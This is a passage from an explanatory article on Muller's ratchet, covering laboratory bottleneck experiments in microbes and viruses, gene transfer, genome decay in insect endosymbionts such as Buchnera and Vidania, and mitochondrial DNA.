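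Bacteria can also adapt to the transfer routine. In *Frequent Beneficial Mutations during Single-Colony Serial Transfer of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, lines of a bacterium that causes pneumonia gained fitness despite their single-colony bottlenecks, because they became better at surviving the short periods between transfers when their colonies had stopped growing. An experiment with single founders can therefore underestimate how many harmful mutations arise, and a line's improvement does not mean it has avoided them.

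### Looser bottlenecks and a meltdown in yeast

A yeast experiment published in 2001 came closer to the conditions of Muller's ratchet, because selection could act on the populations. The researchers started 12 populations from a normal strain and 12 from an otherwise identical strain that mutated about a hundred times as often. Every day for 175 days, or roughly 2,900 generations, they transferred a fixed fraction of each culture to fresh medium. The effective population size, the size of an ideal population with the same amount of genetic drift, was about 250. The cultures doubled 16 or 17 times between transfers, so an effective size of 250 implies that only about 30 cells founded each new culture.

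Transferring a fixed fraction of each population every day allowed a mutational meltdown, because a population that grew more slowly would have fewer cells to transfer the next day. If its growth fell from 16.6 to 15 doublings a day, it would shrink by two-thirds at every transfer. Two of the 12 fast-mutating populations died out. The normal populations showed no tendency to shrink, and their fitness increased on average.

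The researchers showed that accumulated mutations were responsible for one of the two extinctions. They had frozen samples of that population before and after a sharp fall in its fitness. Populations restarted from the later sample died out repeatedly, while those restarted from the earlier sample survived. An accident during a transfer, such as an unusually small drop of culture, could not explain this difference. The result is good evidence that meltdown can happen, although it took a hundredfold increase in the mutation rate, and even then 10 of the 12 populations survived.

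A raised mutation rate does not guarantee decline either. *Evolution of Pseudomonas aeruginosa toward higher fitness under standard laboratory conditions* describes five lines of a bacterium with a defect in mismatch repair, the system that corrects copying errors. The researchers put the lines through 45 bottlenecks, transferring 100 cells every 12 hours. Over about 870 generations, the lines adapted to the laboratory and became fitter. In that experiment at least, 100 founders were enough for selection to outweigh harmful mutations. The yeast experiment ran for more than three times as many generations, with fewer founders.

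The decline was faster when researchers combined a high mutation rate with single founders. Bull (2003) studied lines of T7, another bacteriophage, that had gone through 120 liquid cultures containing a mutation-causing chemical, with a single-plaque bottleneck after every five cultures. Their fitness was severely reduced after the 24 bottlenecks. Zhang, Shitut and colleagues (2022), in *Mutational meltdown of putative microbial altruists in Streptomyces coelicolor colonies*, studied a soil bacterium whose colonies regularly produce mutant cells. These cells lack large pieces of the genome but make extra antibiotic, which helps the rest of the colony. The mutants kept deteriorating when passed from spore to spore for 25 cycles, but ordinary cells did not.

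Extinction alone is limited evidence for the ratchet. In *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, lines of a single-celled pond organism died out at a rate of 1.25 per bottleneck, compared with about 0.01 in the yeast and 0.06 in an experiment with fast-mutating bacteria. Single-letter mutations probably cannot explain such rapid losses. *Tetrahymena* has a large nucleus that divides without splitting its chromosomes evenly, so a line can lose whole chromosomes by chance. This is also a copying error, but a much larger one than the ratchet models assume.

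The table gives the outcomes of the experiments that followed lines for a known number of transfers or generations.

| Organism | Founders at each transfer | Lines | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salmonella* | very few | 444 | 1,700 generations | about 1% noticeably slower |
| *E. coli* (Kibota and Lynch) | 1 | 50 | 300 transfers | at least 1.3 harmful mutations per line |
| *E. coli* (colony selection study) | 1 | 22 | 80 transfers | average growth fell, but 7 lines beat the ancestor |
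| *Pseudomonas*, defective repair | 100 | 5 | 45 transfers | fitness rose |
| Yeast, normal mutation rate | about 30 | 12 | 175 transfers | fitness rose on average |
| Yeast, 100 times the mutation rate | about 30 | 12 | 175 transfers | 2 died out |

### Regrowth in large populations

A damaged line usually recovers if researchers let it grow in large numbers again. Burch and Chao showed this in 1999 with a φ6 virus that had lost fitness through single-plaque transfers. They founded new populations from it and transferred between 10 and 10,000 viruses each time. According to Singhal and colleagues, populations with small bottlenecks recovered through a series of mutations with small benefits, while those with large bottlenecks recovered faster through mutations with large effects.

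Helpful mutations with large effects are rare, so a virus that has one is unlikely to be among the ten that start the next population. A transfer of 10,000 viruses is much more likely to include one. Mutations with small benefits are more common, so even a small sample often includes some. Because some of these are compensatory, a population can regain its fitness while the number of harmful mutations it carries continues to increase.

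Recovery differs between viruses. Novella reports that fitness rises linearly in φ6 but exponentially in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Strains of the livestock virus that have been through repeated bottlenecks recover in two phases, the first faster than the second. Selection at first mainly favors the best variants already in the population, after which further gains depend on new beneficial mutations.

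A few strains recover slowly. Novella notes that repeated bottlenecks can reduce a virus's ability to adapt, so that its fitness stays flat long after selection resumes, and that as few as two or three mutations can cause this. The slow strains did not differ from the others in the number of mutations gained by the time their fitness recovered, which suggests that their beneficial mutations helped less. Although most strains recover fairly quickly, fitness measured at the end of a bottleneck phase may therefore not reflect all the damage.

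Recovery can even begin during the bottlenecks. In experiments by Cristina Escarmís and colleagues, foot-and-mouth disease virus lost fitness at first through repeated plaque transfers, then stabilised and survived for long periods. Other viruses died out under the same treatment. Novella attributes the stability to frequent compensatory mutations and to epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on the others in the genome. Burch and Chao found in 2004 that additional mutations did less harm to φ6 viruses that were already unfit. Because the harm is smaller, selection is also less able to remove these mutations. Jain's model had the opposite pattern, in which each mutation did more harm than the last, and this slowed the ratchet.

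### Gene exchange in φ6 and yeast

Mutation can restore lost fitness only as fast as suitable mutations arise. Gene exchange can restore it faster in φ6 because the virus's genome is split into three segments. When two viruses infect the same cell, their offspring can inherit segments from both, which is called reassortment. Suppose one parent has a harmful mutation on its large segment and the other has one on its small segment. If each segment is equally likely to come from either parent, a quarter of the offspring have neither mutation and a quarter have both.

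If both φ6 parents have a mutation on the large segment, even at different positions, swapping whole segments cannot produce offspring without either mutation. φ6 viruses hardly ever cut and rejoin a segment, so each segment is in effect a very short asexual genome.

Chao and his colleagues tested the idea in the 1990s by letting damaged φ6 viruses infect the same cells. Some hybrids were fitter than either parent, and selection could remove those that had inherited the damaged segments from both. In one experiment, damaged populations first recovered some fitness through new mutations, and crosses between them then gained significantly more than mutation could explain. The researchers regarded this as indirect support for the ratchet as an explanation of sex, and they also proposed an alternative explanation. But the experiments show directly that exchange can reverse the loss of fitness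 if the damage is on different segments.

A different experiment gave a result less favourable to genetic exchange. Paul Turner and Chao kept three φ6 lineages at 5 viruses per cell, so that most infected cells contained several viruses. They kept three others at 2 viruses per 1,000 cells, so that viruses almost always infected alone. After 250 generations, the lineages with frequent exchange had adapted well to crowded cells but performed poorly when each virus infected a cell alone. The other lineages had improved under both conditions. Turner and Chao later wrote that φ6 adapted fastest when co-infection was rare.

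They explained the result by the evolution of cheaters. In a crowded cell, a virus can gain by using proteins that other viruses make, even if it makes fewer itself. Such viruses spread in the crowded lineages, and the population became less productive as they replaced the others. The outcome follows the Prisoner's Dilemma from game theory, in which each player does better by cheating, but all are worse off if everyone cheats. According to Singhal and colleagues, nobody has yet confirmed how these viruses cheat. The cheaters may pack their genomes into new virus shells more efficiently than other viruses do.

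Sharing a cell also protects damaged viruses. Froissart, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Co-infection Weakens Selection Against Epistatic Mutations in RNA Viruses*, point out that a virus with a broken gene can use the working protein of a healthier virus in the same cell, and its defect then does it little harm. Co-infection lets viruses exchange genes, which can undo the ratchet, but it also weakens the selection that has to remove the worst hybrids. How useful it is probably depends on whether the viruses regularly return to infecting cells alone.

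Population size also matters, as Felsenstein had argued. In another φ6 experiment, one virus in ten came from a heat-adapted stock, and the mixed population went through a bottleneck of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 viruses before growing at high temperature. Reassortment sped up adaptation in the small populations but not in the large ones.

Sexual and asexual reproduction are easier to compare in yeast, because a yeast cell can reproduce either way and does not need to share a host. Zeyl (1997) started sexual and asexual populations from nearly identical cells. Some grew on glucose, the usual laboratory sugar, to which the yeast was already well adapted, and others grew on galactose. Sex increased fitness on glucose but had no detectable effect on galactose. If the main benefit of sex were to combine new beneficial mutations, that benefit should have been clearest on galactose, the less familiar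 sugar. The result fits better with sex helping to remove harmful mutations, although it does not show that the ratchet had caused them to build up.

### Horizontal gene transfer in bacteria

Bacteria reproduce by splitting in two, but many also acquire DNA from cells that are not their parents, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. A bacterium may take up loose DNA from dead cells or receive it through direct contact with another bacterium, a process called conjugation. In transduction, a bacteriophage accidentally packs a piece of one bacterium's DNA and delivers it to another. If the new piece is similar to a stretch of the recipient's chromosome, it can replace that stretch. An intact gene can therefore replace a broken one without sexual reproduction.

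*Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* models cells that take up DNA from dead cells. In the model, mutations stop accumulating once uptake is frequent enough, and the required frequency is lower in larger populations. This held even when the class of cells with the fewest mutations was large enough for the ratchet to turn slowly.

The result is surprising because DNA from dead cells carries more harmful mutations than DNA from living ones. If living cells average U/s harmful mutations per genome, dead cells average about U/s + 1, since cells with more mutations are more likely to die. In the earlier example of a million cells with an average of 10 harmful mutations per genome, the DNA from dead cells would have about 11. Taking up this DNA therefore does slightly more harm than good on average, and it reduces the steady size of the class with the fewest mutations.

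Taking up DNA helps in the rare cases when an intact piece replaces the damaged part of an otherwise good genome. Selection can then multiply that genome and remove the many failures. A larger population produces more of these rare successes in each generation, so each cell doesn't need to take up DNA as often. The mutations still have to be harmful enough for selection to act on, and those in the simulated gut bacteria of *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* were too mild.

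A gene that lets a bacterium make its own nutrients is a better candidate for rescue, because losing it can be fatal. *E. coli* uses about 60 genes to make all 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A strain that can no longer make one of them may grow just as well where its surroundings supply that amino acid, but it stops growing where they don't. These abilities are easily lost, and some of Andersson and Hughes's *Salmonella* lines became unable to make an amino acid during their bottlenecks. Wild *E. coli* has nevertheless generally kept all of them.

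Lindahl, Berruga-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, set out to explain why *E. coli* keeps the ability to make its own amino acids. The average *E. coli* gene stops working about once every 1 to 10 million cell divisions. Because 59 genes are essential for making amino acids, at least one of them breaks every 17,000 to 170,000 divisions on average. Without selection, a lineage dividing only once a day would lose one every 46 to 460 years. Selection often cannot prevent this loss, because *E. coli* frequently reaches a new host as a single cell.

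Lindahl and colleagues tested whether compensatory mutations could make up for the lost genes. They took 59 strains, each with one of the genes completely deleted so that no back mutation could restore it. They spread about a billion cells of each strain on plates without amino acids and waited five days for any to grow. Only 10 strains produced cells that could grow, at frequencies between 7 in 100 billion and 4 in 100 million. Even the highest of these frequencies was below the estimated rate at which mutations inactivate an average gene.

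The rescued cells had compensated for the missing gene in several ways. Some had made 10 to 50 extra copies of a stretch of DNA containing the gene for another enzyme that can do the missing enzyme's job very weakly. Others had altered an enzyme so that it released a half-finished product that the cell could use to make the missing amino acid. These solutions usually left the cells growing much more slowly than normal *E. coli*. After one day, most of the 15 rescued strains that Lindahl and colleagues measured had multiplied at least ten times less. Many of the extra copies would also disappear once the cells no longer needed them.

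Lindahl and colleagues supplied DNA from healthy *E. coli* to the 49 strains that compensation could not restore, once by conjugation and once with a bacteriophage. Each method restored the ability to grow without amino acids in all 49. They conclude that wild *E. coli* probably relies on gene transfer to keep these genes, partly because a single-letter difference in natural strains is about 50 times more likely to have come from exchange than from mutation.

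The experiment gives strong evidence that single compensatory mutations cannot keep the genes intact, but the evidence that gene transfer does so in nature is more indirect. Many natural mutations change only one letter and can be undone by a back mutation, which the experiment ruled out by deleting whole genes. The test would also have missed rescues that need several mutations in a row. Wherever amino acids are scarce, selection alone can remove the broken strains, as long as enough healthy cells are present to replace them. Transfer also needs at least one neighbour that still has the intact gene.

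Selection for these genes weakens when a bacterium lives permanently in a place that supplies amino acids. For example, *Shigella* is a close relative of *E. coli* that specialises in infecting humans, and strains collected from patients have usually lost the ability to make at least one amino acid.

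## Buchnera and other bacteria that live inside insects

Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap, which contains plenty of sugar but too little of the amino acids that animals cannot make. *Buchnera aphidicola*, a relative of *E. coli*, lives in special cells in the aphid's body and makes the missing amino acids. It is an endosymbiont, a microbe that lives inside another organism. *Amino acid transporters implicated in endocytosis of Buchnera during symbiont transmission* notes that aphids cured of *Buchnera* fail to reproduce and that *Buchnera* cannot live outside aphids. The partnership is more than 100 million years old, so biologists can use it to study the effects of bottlenecks over a much longer period than any laboratory experiment could cover.

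### From mother to egg

A mother aphid passes some of her *Buchnera* to each egg or embryo, and the bacterium seems to have no other way of reaching a new host. The family tree of *Buchnera* matches that of the aphids, which would not happen if the bacteria often moved between aphid species. Strains from different aphids therefore almost never meet. *Buchnera* also lacks recA, a gene that bacteria normally use to recombine DNA.

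Microscope counts show about 850 bacteria in each egg of one aphid species, 1,800 in the pea aphid and more than 8,000 in a third species. A newborn pea aphid already has more than 119,000. Only some of the bacteria that enter an egg leave lasting descendants. To estimate how many do, researchers bred pea aphids that carried two closely related *Buchnera* variants and tracked each variant's share over the generations. If half of a mother's bacteria belong to one variant and 1,800 of them independently found each daughter's population, the variant's share in a daughter will typically be within a percentage point or so of one half. With 15 founders, the typical deviation is 13 points. The changes the researchers observed implied an effective population size of only 10 to 20.

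Selection among the bacteria is weak in a population that small. With 15 founders, a mutation that reduces a bacterium's share by 1 per cent per aphid generation takes over an aphid line about 86 per cent as often as a harmless mutation.

The ratchet can also operate across a whole aphid species. Many aphids mate during part of their life cycle, which mixes their own genes but not those of *Buchnera*, because *Buchnera* is inherited only from the mother. The *Buchnera* of an aphid species is therefore a clonal population spread over many insects. It loses the class with the fewest harmful mutations when the last aphid line carrying that class dies out or the *Buchnera* in that line mutate further.

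### Moran's comparison of 1996

The evolutionary biologist Nancy Moran realised that if many new mutations are mildly harmful, small clonal populations like those of endosymbionts should fix more of them than large populations do, and their genes should change faster. In *Accelerated evolution and Muller's rachet in endosymbiotic bacteria*, Moran (1996) tested this with all the endosymbiont sequences she could find, from five groups of bacteria, in GenBank, a public DNA database.

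Moran first compared the gene for 16S ribosomal RNA, part of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, and found that it had changed faster in the endosymbionts than in free-living bacteria. In *Buchnera* it changes by about 1 to 2 per cent every 50 million years, nearly twice as fast as in free-living relatives.

Faster change is not necessarily harmful, so Moran also looked at genes for proteins. Three DNA letters encode each amino acid, and different triplets can encode the same one, so some mutations change the protein while others are silent. Biologists divide the rate of protein-changing substitutions by the rate of silent ones to get a ratio called omega, or dN/dS. Purifying selection removes most protein changes, which keeps omega well below one.

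As in the example of Ohta's ratchet, protein-changing mutations that each reduce fitness by 0.1 per cent become fixed almost as often as harmless ones in a population of 100 and practically never in one of 10,000. In a population of 1,000, they become fixed about 31 per cent as often. Silent changes become fixed at the same rate in all three if they have no effect on fitness. A smaller population should therefore have a higher omega, and Moran found that the speed-up in *Buchnera* was concentrated at the protein-changing sites.

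This pattern also counted against the explanation that selection favoured the DNA letters A and T for their own sake. Such selection should have made silent sites change especially fast, because letters there can change without damaging a protein. *Buchnera* DNA is unusually poor in G and C, which make up only about 28 per cent of it, but Moran attributed this shortage to a bias in mutation.

Lambert and Moran (1998), in *Deleterious mutations destabilize ribosomal RNA in endosymbiotic bacteria*, looked for more direct signs of damage. Ribosomal RNA must fold into the right shape to work, and pairs of matching letters hold that shape together. They found that one large section of the molecule was 15 to 25 per cent less stable in endosymbionts than in their free-living relatives, and that each endosymbiont lineage had lost stability separately. This is stronger evidence of harm than the faster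 rate alone, but it does not show how much the less stable RNA slows a cell's growth.

In an interview with Sridhar (2019), *Revisiting Moran 1996*, Moran recalled that her collaborator Paul Baumann had doubted the argument at first because the aphid partnership seemed to work well. Some population geneticists objected that she had not clearly distinguished the ratchet from genetic drift. Drift alone can fix mildly harmful mutations, as in Ohta's ratchet, even where genes recombine freely. Moran's comparison shows that harmful mutations accumulated, but it cannot separate the effect of small population size from that of clonality. Ohta supported the paper and cited endosymbionts as evidence that slightly harmful mutations matter in evolution.

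### Other explanations for the faster change

In 2002 another group of researchers argued that a higher mutation rate explained most of the acceleration, and later evidence partly supports them. Silva and Santos-Garcia (2015), in *Slow and Fast Evolving Endosymbiont Lineages*, compared nine lineages from four groups of insect endosymbionts. The rates of silent and protein-changing substitutions rose and fell together across lineages, differing by up to a thousandfold.

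Drift cannot cause such differences in the rate of silent change. If each genome gains μ harmless mutations per generation, a population of N genomes gains Nμ. Each mutation has a 1/N chance of becoming fixed, so harmless mutations become fixed at the rate μ, whatever the population size. The differences among lineages must therefore come mostly from how many mutations arise per year, which depends on how often the bacteria divide and how well they repair their DNA. But more mutations per year would raise the silent and protein-changing rates in the same proportion, so this cannot by itself explain Moran's finding that the protein-changing sites sped up most.

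The loss of repair genes fits partly into the same explanation, because it raises the mutation rate and so speeds up the ratchet. Moran suggested, more surprisingly, that the apparent loss of one repair gene in *Buchnera* might be a response to the mutational load. One way this could work is if faulty repair turns deaths into lasting mild damage, as Gabriel and colleagues argued it can. Aphid lines with the defect would also have to outlast the others, and nobody has shown that they did.

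Life inside a host might also be easier, so that protein changes that would harm a free-living bacterium do not harm an endosymbiont. This would raise omega without more drift. However, the acceleration affects every *Buchnera* gene that researchers have examined, including those used to make amino acids for the aphid, which are clearly still under selection.

Funk, Wernegreen and Moran (2001), in *Intraspecific variation in symbiont genomes*, used variation within a species to distinguish relaxed selection from strong drift. If selection has merely relaxed, harmless variants should build up and individuals should differ at many sites. If drift is strong, it should remove most variants soon after they arise, leaving individuals nearly identical even though species differ. The *Buchnera* they sampled from one aphid species varied very little, which favours drift. The result is not decisive,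 because a single beneficial mutation can also remove variation from a clonal population by carrying its whole genome to fixation.

In the experiment with mixed *Buchnera* variants, some had an advantage of as much as 50 per cent per aphid generation over their neighbours. A new variant with that advantage has roughly a 60 per cent chance of taking over a population that starts with 15 founders, compared with 7 per cent for a neutral variant. One of the variants with an advantage had no measurable effect on the aphids. Competition among the bacteria can therefore also speed up protein evolution, a cause that Moran's 1996 explanation did not include.

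Drift is still the best explanation for the shift towards harmful changes, but it does not fully explain the rate of change. Differences in mutation rate account for much of the variation among endosymbionts, and competition inside the insect adds an amount that nobody has measured across the genome.

### How endosymbiont genomes shrink

The first complete *Buchnera* genome, published in 2000, showed how many genes the bacterium had lost. Its free-living ancestor probably had about 4,500 genes, while *Buchnera* has 400 to 600, on a genome of 420,000 to 650,000 letters. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* sets out the usual explanation. Mutations inactivate genes that selection fails to protect, and because bacteria lose short stretches of DNA more often than they gain them, the broken genes gradually disappear. An endosymbiont that never takes up foreign DNA cannot get a lost gene back.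 Mutation also changes G and C into A and T more often than the reverse.

But a small genome is not in itself evidence of the ratchet. A gene for surviving in soil is useless inside an aphid, so losing it does the bacterium no harm. Gene loss adds to the load only if the gene was still useful, and after 100 million years it is often impossible to tell whether it was. *Buchnera* has lost genes that bacteria normally need to survive, so at least some of the losses probably did harm when they happened, unless the aphid was already supplying the missing function.

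Most of the shrinkage happened early. Tamas, Klasson and colleagues (2002), in *50 million years of genomic stasis in endosymbiotic bacteria*, compared two *Buchnera* genomes that separated 50 to 70 million years ago. Neither had gained a gene or rearranged its chromosome since then, although individual DNA letters continued to change and a few more genes broke. *E. coli* and *Salmonella* genomes change their gene content and order more than 2,000 times as readily. Santos-Garcia, Vargas-Chavez and colleagues (2015), in *Genome Evolution in the Primary Endosymbiont of Whiteflies*, found a similar history in the whitefly endosymbiont *Portiera*, with almost no change in gene content or order over more than 125 million years, except in one lineage.

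### Chaperones, host genes and selection among aphids

A protein must fold into a particular shape to work, and many mutations make folding less reliable. *Buchnera* produces large amounts of GroEL, a chaperone, which is a protein that helps others fold. Liz Waters, a biologist who worked on plants, suggested to Moran that the extra GroEL might compensate for the weakened proteins. Later experiments on plants, flies and bacteria supported her idea by showing that abundant chaperones can hide the effects of harmful amino acid changes.

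Unlike a typical compensatory mutation, the chaperone GroEL can help many proteins at once. However, it can't make up for a lost gene, and it may let more damage build up, because selection is less able to remove a new mutation when GroEL hides most of its harm. Shared proteins protect damaged viruses in a crowded cell in much the same way. Chaperones may also fail to protect proteins in hot weather. *Extended genomes* suggests that the heat-sensitive proteins of *Buchnera* may limit where aphids can live.

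The aphids' own genes compensate too. *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* describes aphid genes that came from bacteria, and Moran told Sridhar that researchers have found such genes in several insect groups, where the genes support or control the endosymbionts. The insect's chromosomes recombine whenever it reproduces sexually, so a gene that moves there leaves the clonal genome in which it would otherwise have decayed.

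Selection among aphids also removes damaged *Buchnera*. An aphid whose bacteria make too little of an amino acid has fewer young, so its bacteria have fewer descendants too. The bottleneck between mother and daughter lets harmful mutations take over individual aphid lines, but it also makes selection among those lines more effective, because daughters vary more in the share of damaged bacteria they inherit. Suppose half of a mother's *Buchnera* have a broken gene. With 1,800 independent founders, nearly all her daughters would also have about half, leaving little difference for selection to act on. With 15 founders, about 15 per cent of the daughters start with the defect in at most a third of their bacteria, and another 15 per cent with the defect in at least two-thirds. The second group will have fewer young if the gene matters.

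This selection can only act on defects that affect the aphid. O'Fallon (2008), in *Population Structure, Levels of Selection, and the Evolution of Intracellular Symbionts*, modelled endosymbionts that rarely move between hosts. Below a critical rate of movement, selection could no longer remove harmful mutations effectively.

More movement between hosts can cause a different problem, because it lets bacteria spread without helping the host they leave. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, found that evolution usually favours endosymbionts that exploit their host. This tendency is stronger when endosymbionts move between hosts, are numerous in each host cell, or have a high mutation rate. The host evolves in response, and the outcome is often a stalemate. *Buchnera* passes only from mother to daughter, so it depends on the aphid's reproduction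 but cannot escape a damaged line.

### *Hodgkinia* and its partial genomes

Cicadas, which also live on sap, usually have two endosymbionts, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*. The *Hodgkinia* genome was already tiny, and in many cicada species it has split into several partial genomes. *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* describes how each type of *Hodgkinia* cell now has a different subset of the original genes. Together, the types have all the genes of the ancestral genome, so a cicada needs every type.

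Splitting can begin with ordinary harmful mutations. If one cell loses gene A and another loses gene B, each can survive on proteins that the other makes. Once the last cell with both genes dies, selection must preserve both damaged types. Recombination could reunite A and B in one genome, but *Hodgkinia* has remained split. Losing the complete genome is much like a click of the ratchet, except that the missing functions survive in different cells.

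The split leaves the supply of proteins unbalanced. A gene found in only one cell in a hundred has far fewer copies than a gene in a common cell type, and *Hodgkinia* does not compensate by using its rare genes more heavily.

The mother also must put every type into each egg. If 20 types are equally common and an egg receives 100 *Hodgkinia* cells at random, about 11 per cent of eggs will lack at least one type. With 400 cells, almost no eggs will. But if a type makes up only 1 per cent of the cells, an egg with 100 cells has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and an egg with 400 cells still has a 2 per cent chance.

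In *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018) examined how the splitting of *Hodgkinia* into several lineages affects the bacteria that reach the eggs. Cicadas with a single *Hodgkinia* lineage pass on about one *Hodgkinia* cell for each *Sulcia* cell. According to *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas*, the ratio is 2.4 in cicadas with six lineages and 11.2 in the species with the most complex splitting. Passing on more *Hodgkinia* reduces the risk that an egg lacks one of the lineages, but the cicada must then support more bacteria to do the work a single lineage once did.

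### Replacement by another microbe

Some insects have replaced their old endosymbionts. Moran lists examples from weevils, aphids, scale insects, spittlebugs, cicadas and leafhoppers, but *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* notes that replacements of *Buchnera* are rare. *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* (Allen, Light and colleagues, 2009) reports that sucking lice have at least six distinct groups of endosymbionts. A louse that lives on Old World monkeys is a close relative of the lice of humans and chimpanzees, but its endosymbiont is not closely related to theirs, *Riesia*.

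Replacement can begin with a new microbe that does part of the old one's work. Several aphid groups have acquired a second bacterium that they cannot live without. *Complex host/symbiont integration of a multi-partner symbiotic system in the eusocial aphid* reports that the *Buchnera* genome in these aphids has shrunk from about 600,000 DNA letters to about 400,000, independently in different groups. The lost genes include those for making riboflavin, a vitamin. In some aphids, another bacterium has since replaced the second one.

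The newcomer then enters the same way of life and begins to lose genes itself. Some planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects, have acquired a bacterium called *Tokpelaia*, whose strains are at different stages of this loss. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* reports strains with genomes of about 2 million letters in one planthopper family, and strains with genomes of only 632,000 to 677,000 letters in two other planthoppers. The smaller genomes are about the size of *Buchnera*'s.

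### The smallest genomes

The smallest known bacterial genomes also come from symbionts of planthoppers. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species to study *Sulcia* and a second ancient endosymbiont, *Vidania*. Planthoppers have inherited both for about 263 million years. Two *Vidania* strains have genomes of 50,141 and 52,460 letters, with 68 and 62 protein-coding genes of known function. The smallest genome researchers have designed for a bacterium that can grow on its own, in a rich nutrient broth, is ten times as long.

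| Bacterium | Host | Genome size (thousands of letters) |
|---|---|---|
| *Tokpelaia*, reduced strains | planthoppers | 632–677 |
| *Buchnera*, typical | aphids | about 600 |
| *Buchnera* with a second essential endosymbiont | aphids | about 400 |
| *Sulcia* | planthoppers | 138–180 |
| *Vidania*, full range | planthoppers | 50–137 |

The ancestor of all living planthoppers carried *Vidania* bacteria with at least 169 genes, 43 of which helped to make seven amino acids. The two strains with the smallest genomes can make only one, phenylalanine. They have lost most of the genes that bacteria use to copy their DNA, so the insect probably supplies the missing proteins. *Vidania* now resembles a mitochondrion, the energy-producing part of a cell, which also descends from a bacterium.

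The two smallest genomes evolved separately, in planthopper groups that split about 263 million years ago, yet they kept nearly the same genes. If the ratchet alone had caused these losses, we would expect them to be scattered among planthoppers and to affect different genes in each lineage. All the planthoppers with strongly reduced *Vidania* have also lost *Sulcia*, and some have acquired other bacteria that can make amino acids. Others have changed their diet, such as those that feed on fungi when young.

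Michalik and colleagues conclude that further gene losses at this stage mostly reflect changes in what the host needs. Once another microbe or a new diet supplies an amino acid, selection no longer preserves the gene for making it. Phenylalanine is probably the exception because insects use it to harden and darken their outer shell. The one *Vidania* in the study that has lost the ability to make it lives in a cave-dwelling planthopper, which may not need a hard, dark shell.

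Michalik and colleagues relied on short DNA fragments, so they could not establish whether a new microbe usually arrived before or after *Vidania* lost its genes. Either order would produce the association they found. If the loss came first, the ratchet could have broken useful genes and created the need for a new partner.

### Why these partnerships last

The mutational meltdown that Lynch and colleagues modelled in 1993 would have destroyed these bacteria long ago if nothing had checked it. Allen and colleagues found signs that the decline slows as the partnership between bacterium and insect ages. The 16S ribosomal gene of *Riesia*, which has lived in lice for only 13 to 25 million years, changes by 19 to 34 per cent per 50 million years. In partnerships older than about 100 million years, the gene changes by around 1 to 2 per cent per 50 million years. The age of the partnership accounted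 for 78 per cent of the variation in rates across the endosymbionts they compared.

They suggest that selection grows stronger as the load rises, because a new mutation does more harm to an already weakened endosymbiont. The same pattern slowed the ratchet in Jain's simulations. They could not rule out differences in population size, because they had no estimates of it for these insects. Dating errors are another problem, since an endosymbiont whose age is underestimated may also seem to evolve faster. Such errors could produce part of the trend, though probably not a 15- to 30-fold difference in rates.

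A second comparison of louse endosymbionts supports the same conclusion. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* measured omega in 297 genes and found it was lower in lineages that had changed more since they separated from a common relative. Stronger purifying selection in the older, smaller genomes would explain this. Part of the difference could also come from harmful mutations that selection has not had time to remove from recent lineages.

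Genome shrinkage itself can slow the ratchet. If *Vidania*'s useful genes fall from 169 to 68 and each gene still gains harmful mutations at the same rate, U falls by 60 per cent. With an original U/s of 6, the share of genomes without harmful mutations would rise from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 11. The remaining genes are also mostly essential to the insect or the bacterium, so damaging them is likely to reduce fitness more. The same effect occurs in Schoenmeyr and Wilke's finite-genome model, except that here the host can take over some of the broken functions. The benefit is smaller if the bacterium has also lost repair genes, because each remaining gene then gains mutations faster.

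Large insect populations also help, because selection can act among many hosts. A mildly harmful mutation has almost no chance of spreading through a large population of aphids, even if it easily takes over the bacteria inside one of them. Researchers also mostly study partnerships that survived. If a damaged endosymbiont drives its host extinct, both disappear, and if a new microbe replaces it, only the new partnership remains to be sampled. Ancient partnerships show that some clonal genomes can last for hundreds of millions of years, but not how many others failed. Michalik and colleagues suggest that the cicadas with the most fragmented *Hodgkinia* may be heading for such a failure.

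## Mitochondria

According to *Mitigating Mutational Meltdown in Mammalian Mitochondria* (Rand 2008), the bacterium from which mitochondria descend merged with a very different microbe about two billion years ago. Mitochondria still have their own DNA, which in humans has about 16,570 letters and 37 genes. Thirteen of these genes encode proteins, and the rest help to build them. Genes in the cell's nucleus supply everything else. Some insects have replaced a decaying endosymbiont with a new microbe, but animals cannot replace their mitochondria this way, so an animal's line dies out if its mitochondrial DNA decays badly enough.

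### Why animal mitochondrial DNA resembles a clone

Animals normally inherit mitochondria only from their mothers. A person's mitochondrial DNA therefore comes from one grandparent, while the nuclear chromosomes mix contributions from all four. A cell has many copies of the mitochondrial genome, and some may carry a mutation that others lack, a mixture called heteroplasmy. Two copies in one cell could in principle recombine, but both usually come from the same mother and are nearly identical, so an exchange would usually leave the sequence unchanged.

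Cooper, Burrus and colleagues (2015), in *Similar Efficacies of Selection Shape Mitochondrial and Nuclear Genes*, looked for recombination in the mitochondrial genomes of 38 fruit fly lines from Raleigh, North Carolina. If one position in the genome can be A or G and another can be C or T, four combinations are possible, but a population that doesn't recombine can contain at most three unless the same mutation happens more than once. They found no pair of positions with all four. Recombination should also weaken the association between positions that lie far apart, and they found no such weakening. Loewe (2006), in *Quantifying the genomic decay paradox due to Muller's ratchet*, reports that an intense search has found no sign that human mitochondrial DNA recombines as it passes from mother to child.

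Mitochondrial DNA also mutates much faster than nuclear DNA in most animals, and about ten times faster per letter in the fruit fly. Nearly all new mutations in the fly's mitochondria turn a G or C into an A or T. Most silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, fall on the third letter of a triplet, and 95 per cent of those letters are already A or T. The most common mutations therefore mostly change letters that affect the protein.

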